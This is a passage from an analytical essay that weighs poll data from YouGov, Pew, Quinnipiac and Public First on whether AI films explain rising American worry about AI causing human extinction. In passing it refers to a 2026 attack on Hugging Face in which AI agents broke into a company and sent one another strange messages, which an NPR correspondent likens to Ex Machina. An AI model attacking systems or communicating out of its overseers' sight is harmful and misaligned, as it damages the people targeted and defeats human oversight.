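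The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is the best evidence in the table for a film effect, because *The Final Reckoning* opened between the two surveys. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June survey of 1,112 people. If the March survey was about the same size, the margin on the difference is nearly 6 points, so the rise could just about be chance.

Americans were also becoming more negative about AI in ways that had little to do with the film. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025, before *The Final Reckoning* opened, and then to 47 percent in June. Between March and June, more people also became very concerned that AI would make humans depend on technology, lose creativity and meet face to face less often. The film would have needed an enormous effect to explain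 the rise in concern, since even *The Day After Tomorrow* moved national concern about the climate by about one point at most.

By September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* was reporting a large political split. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. The share has since risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If moderates fall in between, about half the country is now concerned, which would be the highest share in the table.

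### What the worry question measures

A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's wording mixes belief with worry. Someone who says she is "very concerned about the possibility" of extinction may mean that she thinks it quite likely, or that it would be terrible, which is hard to deny. Joan, the pharmacist, who puts the risk at 10 percent and rarely thinks about it, could truthfully give almost any answer.

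People also seem to report more concern about extinction when a survey names a specific cause. In the second April 2023 survey, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. Nobody should worry more about extinction by one cause than about extinction by any cause. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the same error the forecasters made about an invasion of Poland. Similarly, only 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, although the phrase covers both AI and nuclear weapons. A film about Skynet also gives people a specific cause to think about, so a survey taken right after the film might find more concern for this reason alone.

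Younger adults worry more about extinction by AI than older adults do, which counts somewhat against the idea that decades of films made people worry. In an April 2023 survey, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about it, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. A 65-year-old was 26 when *The Terminator* came out, while the adults under 30 were born after *Terminator 2*. But the younger group were also about twice as likely to worry about human extinction in general, so the gap may have little to do with AI. Younger people may also have grown up with more stories about AI, and the survey didn't ask what anyone had watched.

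In 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users were probably younger, which could explain some of the difference.

### Other measures of worry

Pew Research Center repeatedly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. This question measures a vaguer worry than YouGov's, since a person can dislike customer service chatbots without fearing for humanity's survival. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has grown over the years, as has worry about job losses. Its *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that young adults' concern is still rising while their excitement has fallen. Pew conducted its latest survey on 22–28 June 2026, before the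 attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so neither can explain that growth.

Fear for one's own job has changed less consistently. On a question repeated in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24 percent in May 2023 to 21 percent in April 2025, then rose to 30 percent in March 2026. That resembles the dip and recovery in worry about extinction. But on YouGov's question about losing a job or hours to AI, the share stayed at 34 or 35 percent from July 2023 to June 2025, while worry about extinction was rising again. People don't seem to be worrying about extinction simply because they are worried about work.

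Other polls from September 2026 found a good deal of worry but can't show a trend. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This is not directly comparable with the 80 percent who were concerned in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), because the March question was about AI in general. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

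In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during a week of warnings about AI.

### Belief depends on the options

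Polls on how likely extinction is give very different results. In the second April 2023 survey, 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent called extinction because of AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In a poll of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026).

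Those last three figures add up to the 63 percent in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Differences in the polls' answer options probably explain much of the apparent fall in belief from 44 to 27 percent and its rise to 63 percent about three months later. Without changing her opinion, Joan could call her 10 percent a moderate risk and be counted in the Politico poll's 63 percent, but be left out of the 27 percent in The Argument's poll because she would not call extinction likely.

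Surveys record the least concern about AI when they ask people to compare it with other threats. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9 to 16 percent in each country included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war. Someone who sees AI as a real danger could still leave it out because they think three other causes are more likely.

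Public First also asked its questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, 55 to 65 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country. On average, 12 percent thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The American figure was 17 percent, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11. Audiences in all six countries know Hollywood's films, so the films alone give no reason to expect this difference, though Americans may well watch more of them.

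### Few people make AI a priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI likely to cause extinction but did not name it, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So only about one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two. The poll also suggests that about two-thirds of those who named AI did not think extinction likely, though with numbers this small, rounding could change that fraction a good deal.

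The usual claim about films is weakest in assuming that people who believe in the risk will treat it as a priority (premise 4), since most of these voters did not. The claim in Jain's headline that they don't care goes too far, because each voter could name only two issues and may care about a third. Extinction might also seem remote to some of them, as it did to students in Budapest. The poll came before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may rank higher now.

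Support for doing something about AI is much broader, and it was already broad before those events. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 percent agreed with the scientists' statement that the risk should be a global priority. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. In a survey that finished on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 48 percent of Americans wanted AI to be much more regulated. In a Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

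Support for a pause in AI development, which would require a real sacrifice, has not clearly risen along with worry. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the open letter's argument for a pause, and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. In September 2026, 48 percent of Americans told Public First that they wanted a pause, and 31 percent wanted development to continue. The later question did not limit the pause to six months and offered continued development, with its benefits, as the alternative, so the lower figure doesn't mean that support has fallen. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

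As with *The Day After*, people who agree about a danger can disagree about what to do. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of people on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But Trump voters favoured a pause by only 44 percent to 40, compared with 58 to 28 on the left. Nearly half of Trump voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

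### What the timing rules out

By 2016 about four in five Americans had seen at least one AI film, and *The Terminator* had come out before many poll respondents were born. Worry about extinction from AI fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then later rose again. Familiarity with the famous films stayed much the same over that time, so the films cannot fully explain the recent rise.

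New viewers could not make much difference either. Suppose that everyone in the remaining 19 percent had since watched *The Terminator*, and that it made them more likely to worry by 11 percentage points, the whole gap between viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*. The national total would rise by

0.19 × 11 = 2.1 points

The rise from the end of 2024 is at least 7 points based on the June 2025 figure alone, and probably about twice that by September 2026.

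The argument concerns changes in worry, not its overall level. Without half a century of films, 20 percent of Americans might have been worried about extinction in 2024 instead of 36 percent, and polls that began in 2023 could not show that difference.

The timing also doesn't identify any one event as the cause. The attack on Hugging Face and the developers' warnings came within two months of each other, and YouGov's figures don't show when liberals and conservatives began to diverge. Most people in the August focus groups hadn't heard of the attack, which suggests news of it hadn't yet reached much of the country. Jacob Coxon's widely viewed resignation post was more likely to have done so. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can raise awareness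 of existential risk even without an incident. But worry fell after the best-known such statement, in May 2023, so a warning isn't always enough to raise concern.

Politics may also have affected public concern. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the race. People often take their opinions from politicians they trust. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 and have presumably seen many of the same films, so the films alone probably don't explain the 17-point gap that has since opened between them.

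### Films as a frame for the news

Someone who thinks the films matter can reply that they shaped how people interpret later news. A person who knows *The Terminator* can connect news about AI agents breaking into a company to a story about killer machines, while somebody who has never heard of killer machines might take it for an ordinary computer crime. The films would then make the news more alarming even if nobody had watched one recently.

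Suppose that 80 percent of a country knows the story of Skynet, and that news of an attack makes them 15 points more likely to worry. It makes the other 20 percent only 5 points more likely. Worry in the whole country rises by 13 points:

0.80 × 15 + 0.20 × 5 = 13

If nobody had known the story, and the news had affected everyone as it did that 20 percent, worry would have risen by only 5 points. The films would be responsible for the other 8 of the 13 points, even though a poll would show worry rising right after the attack and not after any film. The timing argument rules out only the films acting alone, so this remains possible.

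NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026, is an example of people using films in this way. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, compared the Hugging Face attack to *Ex Machina*. He said that viewers realise at the end of the film that they never knew what Ava was thinking, and that the strange messages the agents sent one another gave him the same feeling. His colleague Scott Detrow had interviewed Coxon, and the warning that AI could "utterly dominate us" reminded him of *The Matrix*. Reading about AI-controlled drones in Ukraine reminded him of *The Terminator*, from which he drew the sweeping lesson that AI will come to kill you if you give it too much power.

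The discussion can't show that the films made either man more worried, because NPR had invited them to talk about films. Brumfiel used *Ex Machina* to make a limited point about how little people understand AI systems, which is true regardless of the film. Detrow came closer to the mistake Yudkowsky describes, treating *The Terminator* as a precedent, although he didn't think AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear weapons.

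People's stated reasons give little support to the idea that films are foremost in their minds. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the 2023 statement, fewer than 3 percent mentioned science fiction, but these were people rejecting the warning. To test whether films influence how people read the news, it would be more useful to know what comes to mind for those who have just become worried, though even they might not notice the influence.

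In a better test, pollsters would ask a large panel now which AI films they know and how worried they are about AI, then ask about their worry again after the next serious incident. If worry rose more among people who know the films than among similar people who don't, that would support the reply, though the comparison group would be very small because hardly anyone knows none of the films. It might be easier to compare people who mainly know films about hostile machines with people who mainly know films about friendly ones.

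People can also think about AI risk through frames other than film. When the NPR host asked Brumfiel what he made of the insiders' warnings, he cited the history of nuclear weapons. He said the people who built the bomb knew it was a bad idea but feared that someone else would build it first.
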